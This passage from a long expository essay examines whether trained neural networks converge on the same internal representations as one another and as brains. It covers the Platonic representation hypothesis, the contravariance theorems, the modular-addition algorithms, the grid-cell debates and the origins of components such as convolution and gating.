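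But the nearest neighbours among a thousand pictures may not be very close. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million pictures and captions to choose from, and the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more choice, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the size of the collection alone doesn't explain the fall.

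When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1 per cent of items, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. Vision and language models agree about broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions increased the similarity between the models only up to 100 to 250 words. Recent language models have also stopped becoming more similar to vision models as they improve on tests of reasoning and knowledge, although the older trend partly continues on tests closer to predicting text.

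You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They linked all the items in each representation into a single network with the shortest possible total length, like the shortest set of roads that connects every town. The networks from larger models had more links in common, even after the correction for chance.

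The models agreed much less about the lengths of the links. In the score that You and colleagues used, a shared link earned less credit the more its length differed between the models. On a lenient setting, a link that differed by 10 per cent still earned about 91 per cent of full credit, and the average score fell to 83 per cent of its original value. On a strict setting, such a link earned almost nothing, and the average fell to 5.5 per cent. Stricter settings were bound to lower the score, but they also weakened the tendency of larger models to agree more.

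You et al. used the same small collection of about a thousand pairs, so the objection based on larger collections also applies to the links they reported. Each of the 204 model pairs in their main test, which Gröger et al. also used, consisted of two transformers. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether networks with different architectures would converge.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar internal structures are not enough to show that two models represent the same reality. Two models might both place polar bears close to snow because the two often appear together in photographs and captions. The similarity could then come from photographers' habits more than from representing the bears themselves.

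### When units have to match

The Platonic hypothesis concerns networks that do different tasks, so even its supporters should expect only partial agreement. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove theorems about networks that do the same task. They want to explain why networks that do better at a task often also match brain recordings better.

Each layer of a simple network first computes a weighted sum of its inputs for each unit and adds a constant. It then applies a nonlinearity to each unit's sum separately. A common nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

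The theorems use two definitions of likeness:

- **Weak alignment:** an affine map turns the sums in one network's layer into the sums in the other's, for every input and without losing information. An affine map uses only weighted sums and added constants, as when someone converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.
- **Strong alignment:** each unit in one layer matches a single unit in the other, apart from a possible change of scale.

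Suppose network A has one unit for how far an object is to the right of centre and another for how far it is above centre, with distances to the left or below counted as negative. Network B has one unit for the sum of these two distances and another for the first minus the second. The networks are weakly aligned, because we can calculate each network's values from the other's, but they are not strongly aligned, because no unit in A matches a unit in B.

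The nonlinearity exposes this mismatch. The table shows what happens with two objects, one 1 step left and 2 down, and the other 2 left and 1 down.

| Object | A's sums | A after the nonlinearity | B's sums | B after the nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 left, 2 down | −1, −2 | 0, 0 | −3, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 left, 1 down | −2, −1 | 0, 0 | −3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Network A now outputs the same pair of zeros for the objects, while network B's outputs for them differ. No affine map can turn A's output into B's, because it would have to turn that pair of zeros into two different results.

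A unit's output has a kink at the inputs where its sum passes through zero. Affine maps can stretch and mix outputs, but they can't remove a kink or move it to other inputs. If two networks are weakly aligned at one layer and again at the next, the kinks introduced between those layers must occur at the same inputs, so the units that produce them must match.

This applies only to units that the task uses. For the common nonlinearity above, a unit's sum must be positive for some inputs and negative for others, and the next layer must give its output nonzero weight. If the sum is always positive, the nonlinearity never sets it to zero, so the unit produces no kink that could reveal a mismatch.

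From this, Yamins and Nayebi derive a bound for two networks that are weakly aligned at both layers:

share of matched units ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the fewest units in that layer that any network of that architecture can use and still do the task accurately enough. A larger m means the task is harder for that layer. If the layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80 of them, at least 80 per cent of the units match. If 5 are enough, the theorem guarantees only that 5 per cent match, though more may.

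Real networks are almost never exactly weakly aligned, so a second version of the theorem allows for errors. The guaranteed share falls as the squared error grows.

Two networks with matching units can still differ in the distances between items. If one network has ten copies of a unit and the other has one, the feature that unit detects counts for much more in the first network's distances. Duplicates might explain part of why distances differed between models in the tests of the Platonic hypothesis, although those models did not share a task.

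### Zippering

The bound assumes that two neighbouring layers are already weakly aligned. The zippering theorems explain how the task alone could produce this alignment. If the final layers of two networks are weakly aligned, then under certain conditions the units in the layer before must match one to one. That layer is then aligned too, so the same argument applies to the layer before it, and so on back to the input.

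The name comes from an experiment by Imran Thobani and colleagues, who trained copies of a vision network starting from different random weights. The copies were close to weakly aligned before each nonlinearity, moved apart after it, and came together again when the next layer computed its weighted sums.

The main condition is that the networks are minimal, which roughly means that no layer contains redundant units. Without this condition, two networks could produce the same output even if one had spare units or extra layers whose effects cancel out. Yamins and Nayebi prove that in minimal networks such exceptions are either impossible or so rare that randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of producing one. Trained weights aren't random, however, so training might make the exceptions more likely. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect this but leave the question open.

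The final layers must also match in more than their correct answers. Two networks can name the right object in every photograph but give different scores to the wrong objects, in which case their final layers may not be weakly aligned.

In the version of the theorem for approximate alignment, small differences can also grow from later layers to earlier ones, because each layer can multiply the error by some constant. If that constant were 3, an error at the final layer could become about 59,000 times as large ten layers earlier, and the theorem would guarantee nothing there unless the original error was tiny. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated these constants for real networks, so nobody knows how much alignment the theorem guarantees in practice.

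Transformers only partly fit the theory. The lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer can be weakly aligned, but their individual entries need not match. Researchers have to look for matching parts inside the attention step and the small network that processes each list.

### What the theorems leave out

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that, for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks, convergence between artificial networks and brains is likely to be "mathematically inevitable". This claim concerns what networks learn once their architecture is in place. The theorems compare networks built from similar layers with the same kind of nonlinearity, though the networks can differ in width and, in some versions, in depth. The theorems don't address whether a search among architectures would arrive at such layers.

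Two quite different architectures could each have a minimal solution to the same task. For instance, proving that the shortest merge-sort programs are all alike would not prove that every sorting program must merge.

Applying the theorems to a brain also requires treating it as a stack of such layers. This may be a fair approximation for part of the visual system, but it is much less plausible for the whole brain, which has feedback connections almost everywhere and separate circuits for innate reactions. The proofs also require a single task with a fixed set of inputs, and general intelligence does not fit that description.

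Hard tasks also may not make networks alike in every respect. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 study in which Ann Huang and colleagues trained recurrent networks from different starting weights. The contravariance principle held for the networks' activity, which developed over time in more similar ways on harder tasks, but not for their weights, which became more different.

### Are brains and large models minimal?

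Yamins and Nayebi argue that the billions of weights in modern AI models don't show that the models are far from minimal. They instead compare the number of units a task needs in a layer with the number the layer has. A network can have many interchangeable settings of its weights and still use most of its units. One vision transformer they mention represents each part of a picture with 768 numbers, which is not many given the variety of things in photographs. They also argue that larger language models keep getting better at predicting text, which suggests that the extra units are useful.

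This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of units a task needs depends on how accurately a network must do it. If a model with twice as many units predicts text slightly better, the extra units may be necessary for that improvement, but a much smaller number would still suffice for nearly the same performance. Researchers could find out how many units a given accuracy requires by removing units, or by training narrower networks, and seeing when performance drops. Yamins and Nayebi propose such tests but have not carried them out.

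They speculate that brains are close to minimal because spare neurons use energy. But spare neurons can also be useful, because synapses are unreliable and several neurons that carry similar signals can average out the noise. Exact copies would barely weaken the argument, since they count only once under the definition of strong alignment, but neurons that are only roughly alike are harder to reconcile with the argument.

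Even if brains are nearly minimal, AI models may not be. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, expect tight limits on energy and wiring to push brains toward sparse signals, while plentiful computing power allows AI models to be dense networks with many more weights than they need. In their view, both tend to compress information but do so with different resources. The difference could matter more for the zippering theorems, which require both networks to be minimal.

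### Clocks and pizzas

It can be hard to decide whether two solutions are the same, even for a small arithmetic problem like modular addition. This is addition on a clock face, so on a 12-hour clock 10 plus 5 is 3. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks trained on modular addition used two different procedures, which the researchers called the clock and the pizza.

Both procedures place the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150. The clock procedure adds the angles to get 450 degrees. That is one full turn plus 90 degrees, which is the position of 3.

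The pizza procedure finds the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. For 10 and 5, this point lies on the line through the centre that runs from 45 to 225 degrees. The midpoint between 1 and 2 lies on the same line, and so does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 3. The network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

This fails for opposite numbers such as 4 and 10, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The networks in the study worked with 59 numbers, so no two were exactly opposite, but some pairs came close. The networks handled these pairs by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle were close together on another.

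The architecture strongly influenced which procedure a network learned. Networks with ordinary attention tended to use the clock, while those whose attention gave every input the same fixed weight tended to use the pizza. So networks with different architectures can do the same task in different ways. But this task is easy, because there are only 3,481 possible sums with 59 numbers, few enough for a network to memorise. Under the contravariance principle, easy tasks can have many solutions.

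In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that the clock and the pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. In the earlier example of 10 plus 5 on a 12-hour clock, dividing the two numbers by 3 leaves remainders of 1 and 2, which add up to 3, or 0 after dividing by 3 again. Dividing them by 4 leaves 2 and 1, which add up to 3. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 0 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4 is 3. Each circle in a network gives similar but less precise information about the answer, and together the circles identify it.

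McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and in simpler networks. Their theory also predicts that the number of circles a deep network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions, and their experiments confirmed this. Their description of the shared algorithm is therefore specific enough that it would not fit a network that had memorised all the sums.

Zhong and McCracken can both be right, because they describe the networks at different levels of detail.

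### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks with the same architecture and outputs can also differ internally. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. The program then mutated the parents' networks, sometimes adding units and connections. Visitors had no set target, but they eventually bred a picture of a skull.

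Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into standard layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same picture. The two skulls looked identical. Because each network draws only one picture, they could also display each unit's activity as a picture and see how the skull took shape.

In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and later layers built on it. Separate units handled features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network built the two halves from unrelated patterns, and symmetry appeared only in the final picture. Changing one of its weights distorted the skull in meaningless ways.

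Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it stores one regularity in several separate pieces, and entangled, because those pieces interfere with unrelated features. They found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder images, and the problem remained when they trained networks with ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative numbers to zero.

This doesn't contradict the zippering theorems, because the trained network was not minimal. It used far more distinct patterns than it needed, while the bred network used only 24. Drawing one picture is also easier than recognising objects. But the experiment shows how much two networks can differ when one isn't minimal and the task is easy.

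The researchers also trained a network with the original layout that breeding had produced. Gradient descent could not reproduce the skull at all, although breeding had found a solution with that layout. Even if a hard task has only one compact solution, a search may end at a larger and messier one.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large AI models have similar faults. GPT-3, for example, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but always gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. It seems to have used different methods for the same sum. Such errors become rarer in larger models, but the skull shows that a disorganised network can still produce perfect output.

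They also compare the bred network to a human brain and the trained one to a language model that imitates human writing, though they call the analogy imperfect. If the analogy holds, a model could reproduce human answers without the organisation that generated them. This is much harder to check in a language model than in a network that draws a skull, because no single picture can show all of a language model's behaviour.

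## Whether trained networks come to resemble brains

Two networks can produce the same output in different ways, so testing whether a network works like a brain means comparing the activity inside both. Researchers call the measured similarity of this activity representational alignment. If alignment rises as networks get better at a task that brains also perform, this is some evidence that the task has few good solutions. The zippering theorems would help explain such a trend, but researchers have to measure real networks and brains to find out whether it exists.

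### How researchers measure alignment

In the most common method, researchers show the same pictures to an animal and a network and record the activity in both. They then fit a linear map, which predicts each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units. They might fit the weights on 800 pictures and test the predictions on 200 others. Testing on new pictures is essential because a map with enough weights could reproduce the neurons' responses to the first 800 even if the network had nothing in common with the brain.

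No model can predict a neuron's responses perfectly, because the neuron responds slightly differently each time an animal sees the same picture. Researchers therefore repeat some pictures to estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach. Suppose 60 per cent of the variation in a neuron's responses depends on the picture and the rest is noise. A network that predicts 45 per cent of the variation reaches 75 per cent of the ceiling.

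Other researchers set the ceiling at how well a second animal's neurons predict the responses of the first animal's neuron. If they predict 50 per cent of the variation, a network that predicts 45 per cent reaches 90 per cent of the ceiling. The same network would score differently against another ceiling, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

In a second family of methods, researchers calculate how similar a network's responses are for every pair of pictures, do the same for a brain area, and compare the two sets of similarities. This avoids fitting a map. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of this type, gives a score of 1 if the two systems group the pictures in exactly the same way.

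### Vision networks: a rise and then a plateau

In 2014 Yamins and colleagues compared many convolutional networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area that helps them recognise objects. The networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted the neurons' responses better, although nobody had trained them on brain recordings. The best network predicted about half of the variation in the responses that was not noise. This was strong evidence that the task shapes representations, although the networks' architecture was already based on the visual cortex.

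In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that networks matched the brain better as their accuracy rose, up to about 70 per cent on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting pictures into a thousand categories. Above that level, accuracy was a poor guide to how well a network matched the brain. In 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that the most accurate networks had become worse at predicting the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex. The match improved when the researchers also trained networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people find important.

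Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf then trained more than 600 vision networks of different sizes on different amounts of data. As network size and data increased, the networks' behaviour became steadily more like people's, but the match between their internal activity and that of neurons levelled off.

A plausible explanation is that any system needs features such as edges, textures and simple shapes to recognise objects moderately well. Past that point, higher ImageNet scores require skills that a monkey doesn't need, such as telling apart more than a hundred breeds of dog. This would fit the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, according to which systems are alike where their constraints overlap. It would also mean that the early trend was a poor guide to how closely more capable networks would resemble brains.

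### Six hundred models and four people

The results of the largest comparison are more favourable. In *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025), Guobin Shen and colleagues used brain scans of four people who had each looked at about 25,000 photographs. They showed the same photographs to 594 vision models and gave 36 language models, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, a human-written caption for each photograph.

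The researchers used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity between representations, to compare each model with 180 regions of the cortex. They measured similarity about three quarters of the way through the model's layers, and its alignment score was the average for the 5 per cent of regions it matched best.

Models that performed better were more aligned with the brain. Alignment correlated at 0.89 with language models' combined score on tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions, and at 0.53 with vision models' accuracy on ImageNet. Performance therefore accounts statistically for about 79 per cent of the variation in alignment among language models and 28 per cent among vision models. In both groups, a curve that flattens out fitted the data better than a straight line.

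The language result is less certain than the correlation suggests. Many of the 36 models belong to a few families with similar designs and training data, so they are not 36 independent cases, just as several species of anole lizard are not fully independent evidence of convergence. The better models also tend to be larger, and Gröger and colleagues argue that size alone can inflate similarity scores measured with CKA. However, Shen and colleagues found that measures based on nearest neighbours, which Gröger's correction affected much less, ranked the models in much the same order.

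Shen's team also followed models during training. In a family of vision models, alignment reached about 85 per cent of its maximum a fifth of the way through training, while accuracy rose more gradually. In Pythia, a family of language models, alignment began to rise after 1 per cent of training and was roughly stable after 10 per cent. By then, the models had reached only about half their final performance on two language tests.

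Shen and colleagues suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards high performance, but their appearing early doesn't establish that they are necessary. To test the idea, researchers would have to prevent a model from becoming brain-like and see whether it could still learn. The Pythia results show that a language model can improve a great deal after its overall alignment has stopped rising. In its middle layers, alignment fell somewhat later in training.

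The study provides little support for convergence of architecture. At the same accuracy, transformers were slightly more aligned with the brain than convolutional networks, even though engineers had modelled convolutional networks on the visual cortex. But when the researchers grouped models by which brain regions their layers resembled, models with similar architectures mostly fell into the same group.

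### Language models level off early

Newer studies find that a language model doesn't have to be very large to predict brain activity about as well as current models can. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that models with 3 billion weights did as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, both across the whole brain and in the main language areas. Models with 1 billion did clearly worse. Most methods of compressing a model, such as storing its weights less precisely, preserved how well it predicted brain activity.

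A similar limit applies to training data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes work by Hosseini and colleagues on models trained on 100 million words, an amount a child could plausibly encounter. These models were almost as aligned with the brain as models trained on billions of words. Further training made them better at predicting the next word but no more brain-like.

So alignment with the brain seems to depend on something that language models learn early and don't need to extend as they become more capable. In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues proposed that this is mainly knowledge of the rules and patterns of language. They found that alignment with the brain's language network tracked this knowledge more closely than it tracked reasoning or knowledge of the world. Other parts of the human brain do much of the reasoning, so a plateau in alignment with the language network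 does not rule out growing similarity elsewhere.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) comes closer to the experiment that Shen's proposal requires. The researchers altered language models to make them less aligned with brain recordings while trying to preserve their general ability to model language. The altered models did worse on tests of linguistic skill than control models that had kept their alignment, and the researchers conclude that alignment is crucial for this skill.

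But the experiment doesn't show that a model must be brain-like to use language well. Brain recordings contain information about grammar and meaning, so a model that can't predict them may have lost some of that information. That loss would make it worse at language whether or not it had encoded the information as the brain does. A stronger test would train models from the start to avoid the brain's representations and check whether they still learned to use language well.

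### Other explanations for a high score

A linear map fitted to brain data can make very different networks look equally brain-like. In 2021 Katherine Storrs and colleagues found that varied vision networks all predicted the human inferior temporal cortex well after training and fitting. The map can stretch, shrink and mix a network's units, so it can remove many of the differences between networks.

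Some networks also give the map more to work with. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a network will tend to score higher if its activity varies in many independent directions. They measured this with the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. The ratio is 2 if two directions vary equally, but only about 1.2 if one varies nine times as much as the other, because nearly all the variation is then in one direction. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete's *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) found that networks with a higher ratio predicted activity in the mouse brain better. Two other groups found the same relationship in macaque vision and human hearing.

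The researchers caution that this correlation is not yet strong evidence. Testing the linear map on new pictures also prevents a network from scoring well just because the map has many weights. If brains represent many independent features, a network that does so too is more like a brain in that way. But it may not be like a brain in any other way, and a good prediction doesn't show that the two systems use the same features. Researchers can reduce the problem by requiring individual units to match individual neurons, which allows far less freedom than a linear map.

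In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues found that some untrained language models, with random weights, predicted brain activity well above chance. One interpretation was that the transformer architecture is somewhat brain-like even before training. In 2024, however, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined one of the main data sets and found that the untrained models' success there came from two simple properties, a sentence's length in words and its position in the passage.

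Any resemblance between a network and a brain before training must come from the architecture, the stimuli or the measurement. Training usually improves the match, so these factors do not explain all of it. The best evidence of convergence is therefore the improvement over an untrained copy of the same network.

Human influence on the data is harder to remove. Language models learn from text written by people, and people also wrote the captions in Shen's study. The person who wrote each caption had already picked out what mattered in the photograph. The caption "a dog catches a frisbee" gives a language model the result of human vision, so it is less surprising that the model's representation resembled that of a person looking at the photograph.

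Vision models depend less on human words. In 2021 Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues showed that networks trained without category labels predicted activity in the monkey visual system about as well as networks trained with them. People had still taken and selected the photographs. But because the match did not depend on labels, the evidence that representations converge is stronger in vision than in language, even though Shen's correlation was higher for language.

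### Grid cells as a test case

Most alignment scores average over many neurons. Grid cells allow a more demanding test, because a network would be unlikely to produce their distinctive activity pattern by chance.

Neuroscientists discovered grid cells in 2005 in the rat entorhinal cortex, which is next to the hippocampus. Each cell fires when the rat is at any of many places in a room, and these places form a lattice of equilateral triangles. Grid cells are grouped into modules. Lattices in the same module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another, while spacing differs between modules. Place cells, which are in the hippocampus, usually fire at only one or a few places.

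Researchers have also found grid cells in mice and bats. All these animals are mammals and may have inherited grid cells from a common ancestor, so an artificial network that developed them without copying them from brains would be a more independent case of convergence.

Grid cells help with path integration, or tracking one's position by adding up one's movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a network to do this by having it learn to produce the activity of simulated place cells from information about a simulated animal's movements. Some of its units developed patterns resembling those of grid cells, and the researchers concluded that such patterns emerge in a generic network trained on path integration. If so, the task alone would lead to the brain's unusual solution, down to the behaviour of single cells.

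Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei had trained networks on a similar task and got a different result, square lattices. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues found that the units in Banino's network were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Their own networks learned clear hexagonal lattices, whose points form equilateral triangles, when the units' activity could not be negative and the simulated place cells followed a "centre-surround" pattern. A cell with this pattern is active near its preferred place and suppressed in a ring around it.

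Under these conditions, three very different architectures all learned hexagonal lattices. When the place cells were broader and had no suppressed ring, and negative activity was allowed, all three learned square lattices. In these experiments, the shape of the lattice depended on the constraints and the target, and very little on the architecture.

### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration to see how often grid cells appear across different architectures, training methods and ways of reporting position. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90 per cent learned the task, but only about 10 per cent of those had grid-like activity. A network counted as having grid-like activity if even one of its units passed the test.

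The researchers could not test every combination of settings, so they concentrated on those that had produced grid cells before. The share of networks with grid cells is therefore not an estimate of how often an unguided search would find them. A more even sample would probably have included a smaller share.

The main difference was in how the network had to report its position. Networks that gave it as two coordinates, or as a distance and an angle, learned the task but did not develop grid cells. Nor did those trained to produce place cells with a simple bump of activity around one location. Lattices appeared only when the target was a particular kind of centre-surround pattern. The general form of such a pattern is

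A exp(−d² / 2a²) − B exp(−d² / 2b²)

Here d is the distance from the cell's preferred place. The first term is a bump of activity with width a, and the second subtracts a wider bump with width b. A and B set the heights of the bumps.

The subtraction matters because it changes which wave is strongest in the target. Any such pattern is a sum of waves, as a sound is a sum of pure tones. In a simple bump, the strongest component is constant across space. Subtracting a wider bump weakens it and, with suitable settings, leaves a wave of a certain length as the strongest. A network that learns to reproduce the target then tends to use this wavelength. Three such waves at 60 degrees to one another add up to a hexagonal lattice, and the ban on negative activity makes this combination more likely.

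The researchers' choice of target therefore set the spacing of the lattice. Small changes to the target could make the lattice disappear, and so could chance. In one set of 1,086 runs within the range where theory allowed lattices, only one run produced better grid scores than the usual target did, and two others with the same settings but different random starts did not.

Real place cells have fields of different sizes, and one cell can respond to as many as 20 locations. Networks trained to reproduce place cells with these properties also developed no grid cells, though they tracked their position just as accurately. Even the networks that did develop grid cells almost always had only one module, whereas a rat has several.

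Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that researchers had in effect built the lattices into the target, and that nobody would have predicted grid cells from such networks without already knowing about them. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist not involved in the study, told the McGovern Institute that reproducing a known result is less convincing than predicting a new one, because a network has so many adjustable features.

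### The reply and what remains in dispute

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that their theory already explained these results. Hexagonal lattices appeared robustly when the theory predicted them and were absent when it did not.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that the theory is about the target and explains little about path integration. As evidence, they noted that networks with no information about movement also learn lattices when they have the right target. They also found that networks often failed to develop lattices within the range where the theory predicts them.

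*Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), by Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, compared two of the theory's assumptions with data from real place cells. The theory assumes that individual cells have the centre-surround pattern and that the cells as a group represent all parts of a room in the same way. The data contradicted both assumptions, so the researchers think the brain's grid cells probably arise differently from those in the trained networks.

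Both sides accept that training a network on path integration alone does not guarantee grid cells. They disagree about whether the additional conditions needed to produce them are a natural part of the problem the brain solves. If they are, the networks have found the brain's solution to the same problem. If researchers chose the conditions because they produce grid cells, the resemblance is closer to copying.

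### Which constraints produce grid cells

Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review two decades of this work in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* and find more agreement than the dispute suggests. They argue that grid cells are a good way to represent position accurately and update it from movement within biological limits such as low, non-negative activity.

A simplified one-dimensional example shows the advantage. Suppose an animal moves along a track with 12 positions. If each place cell marks one position, the animal needs 12 of them. Seven cells are enough if three form a module that repeats every three positions and four form a module that repeats every four, because each position then activates a different pair of cells. The modules also make movement easy to track, since one step forward activates the next cell in each module wherever the animal is.

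Dorrell and Whittington calculated the best code for a system with few neurons under different requirements. In the table, "simple readout" means later circuits can only add up weighted signals from individual cells. With a "flexible readout", they can also respond to particular combinations of those signals.

| | No need to track movement | Must track movement |
|---|---|---|
| Simple readout | Place cells with one field each | One module of grid cells |
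| Flexible readout | Place cells with several fields | Several modules of grid cells |

Only one of the four combinations produces several modules, as in the brain. When there are more neurons than positions to represent, place cells are the best code in all four cases. An AI system with plenty of units might therefore not develop grid cells, even if it solved the same navigation problem as a rat. Whether a brain-like solution is best here depends on resource limits as well as the task.

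The calculations concern the best possible code, which training may not find. Dorrell and Whittington also report that standard recurrent networks with grid-like units track movement differently from the brain. In the brain, some grid cells respond only when the animal moves in a certain direction, and they shift the activity to the next cells in the module. The trained networks split the task into separate one-dimensional problems and solve them with other units, whose activity forms stripes across the room. They can track position even without the grid-like units. A network can therefore develop grid-like activity without using it for the same purpose as the brain.

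In the published reviews of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a reviewer objected that this research often mixes two questions. Scientists can use a network to test what grid cells are for if they already know which constraints the brain faces, or to find those constraints if they already know what grid cells are for. A researcher who adjusts both the assumed purpose and the constraints until grid cells appear has not established either.

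A newer model avoids the disputed place-cell target. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a simulated animal's next sensory input from incomplete sensory signals and the animal's turns and speed. The training data included neither the animal's location nor examples of place-cell activity. Of the network's 2,048 units, 58 became grid-like and 307 became place-like. Without further training, the network also reproduced several known effects, such as the breakup of grid patterns in a maze of parallel corridors.

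This is better evidence of convergence than the earlier networks provided, but the result still depended on biological constraints. The researchers required each unit to be either excitatory or inhibitory, as most neurons are, a restriction called Dale's law. Without it, the number of grid-like units among those with no direct input fell from 58 to 3. Part of this drop may be due to chance, because ten networks with different random starts had an average of 30 grid-like units, with a standard deviation of 19. Earlier networks had also developed lattices without Dale's law, so the restriction isn't necessary in every design.

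Place cells also appeared under a wider range of settings than grid cells did. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 combinations of settings and found place cells in nearly all of them. Grid-like patterns, even by a looser standard, appeared mostly when there was more noise in the network and did not appear when too much of the sensory input was missing. A search for a system that can navigate may therefore be much more likely to rediscover place cells than grid cells.

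### One memory task and two brain-like solutions

Research on memory shows more directly how architecture can determine which solution a network learns. In the sequence-memory experiments that Whittington and Dorrell describe, recurrent networks learned one brain-like solution when they had an external memory and a different one when they did not. *A tale of two algorithms* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2025) develops a mathematical theory of both solutions.

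Suppose an animal has to visit four feeders in an order that changes every day. One solution is to hold all four locations in the brain's current activity, each in its own "slot", a pattern of activity reserved for one item. After each visit, the contents move along by one slot, so the next location is always in the same slot. Ordinary recurrent networks learn a similar solution, which resembles activity in the prefrontal cortex.

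The other solution is to store the four locations in the strengths of connections. The animal then only has to track its position in the sequence and use it to retrieve the next location. Networks learn this solution when researchers attach an external memory, such as a Hopfield network, which stores patterns in its connections and can recall a whole pattern from a fragment. The part of the network that tracks position works like the path-integration circuits of the hippocampal formation.

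The task therefore has at least two good solutions, and the designer's earlier choice of whether to give the network an external memory determines which one it learns. The outcome is contingent, but predictable from that choice. The result also makes "brain-like" less informative, because a network with either solution can count as brain-like. Researchers would have to say before the comparison which part of the brain they expect the network to resemble.

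The finding supports the view that a task and an architecture together can lead to the brain's representations. But a search for general AI also has to choose the architecture, and a task that both designs can solve doesn't favor either one. The choice would have to depend on other considerations, such as how long the memories must last or how much activity the system can sustain. The brain has both systems, which suggests that an animal with many different tasks benefits from having both. Whether AI developers will also combine them depends on which tasks they set and which designs they try.

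## What designers and automated searches have arrived at

AI researchers have been designing neural networks since the 1950s, and the designs they have kept are the most direct evidence of where a search for general intelligence leads. But designs they copied from brains do not count as rediscoveries, just as traits that animals inherited from a common ancestor are weak evidence of convergence.

### Where the main components came from

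Convolution is a clear case of copying. Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of brains and computers*, trace it from Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex, through the layered networks that Kunihiko Fukushima built in the 1980s, to modern image recognition. The engineers copied the arrangement of the layers but not the individual filters, which training produces. Early layers usually learn to detect edges, as cells in the visual cortex do. In a 2013 statistical analysis of natural images, Stephens and colleagues found that edges are the simplest and most prominent features, so this resemblance seems to come from the task rather than from copying. The copied part is also optional, since vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and compare them by attention, recognise objects about as well without convolution.

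Backpropagation came from calculus. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors through a calculation, and others derived it independently before David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it in 1986. The brain, however, probably does not use it in its exact form, because the error would have to travel back along paths whose strengths mirrored those of the forward connections. Solé and Seoane describe work by Lillicrap and colleagues that avoids this requirement by returning errors through fixed random connections. The network can gradually adapt until those random signals become useful.

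Gating also began as the answer to an engineering problem. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the best-known version in 1997, in a recurrent network called the LSTM. When a recurrent network learns from events many steps in the past, the training signal has to pass back through every step in between. If each step shrinks the signal by 10 per cent, less than 0.003 per cent of it is left after 100 steps. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of a signal gets through. The network learns when to open and close its gates, which lets it hold a value and its training signal over many steps. In 2017 Rui Costa and colleagues proposed that inhibitory neurons in the cortex also act as gates, although they subtract from signals, whereas LSTM gates multiply them. If they do act as gates, gating is a rediscovery, but so far it matches only a theory of the cortex.

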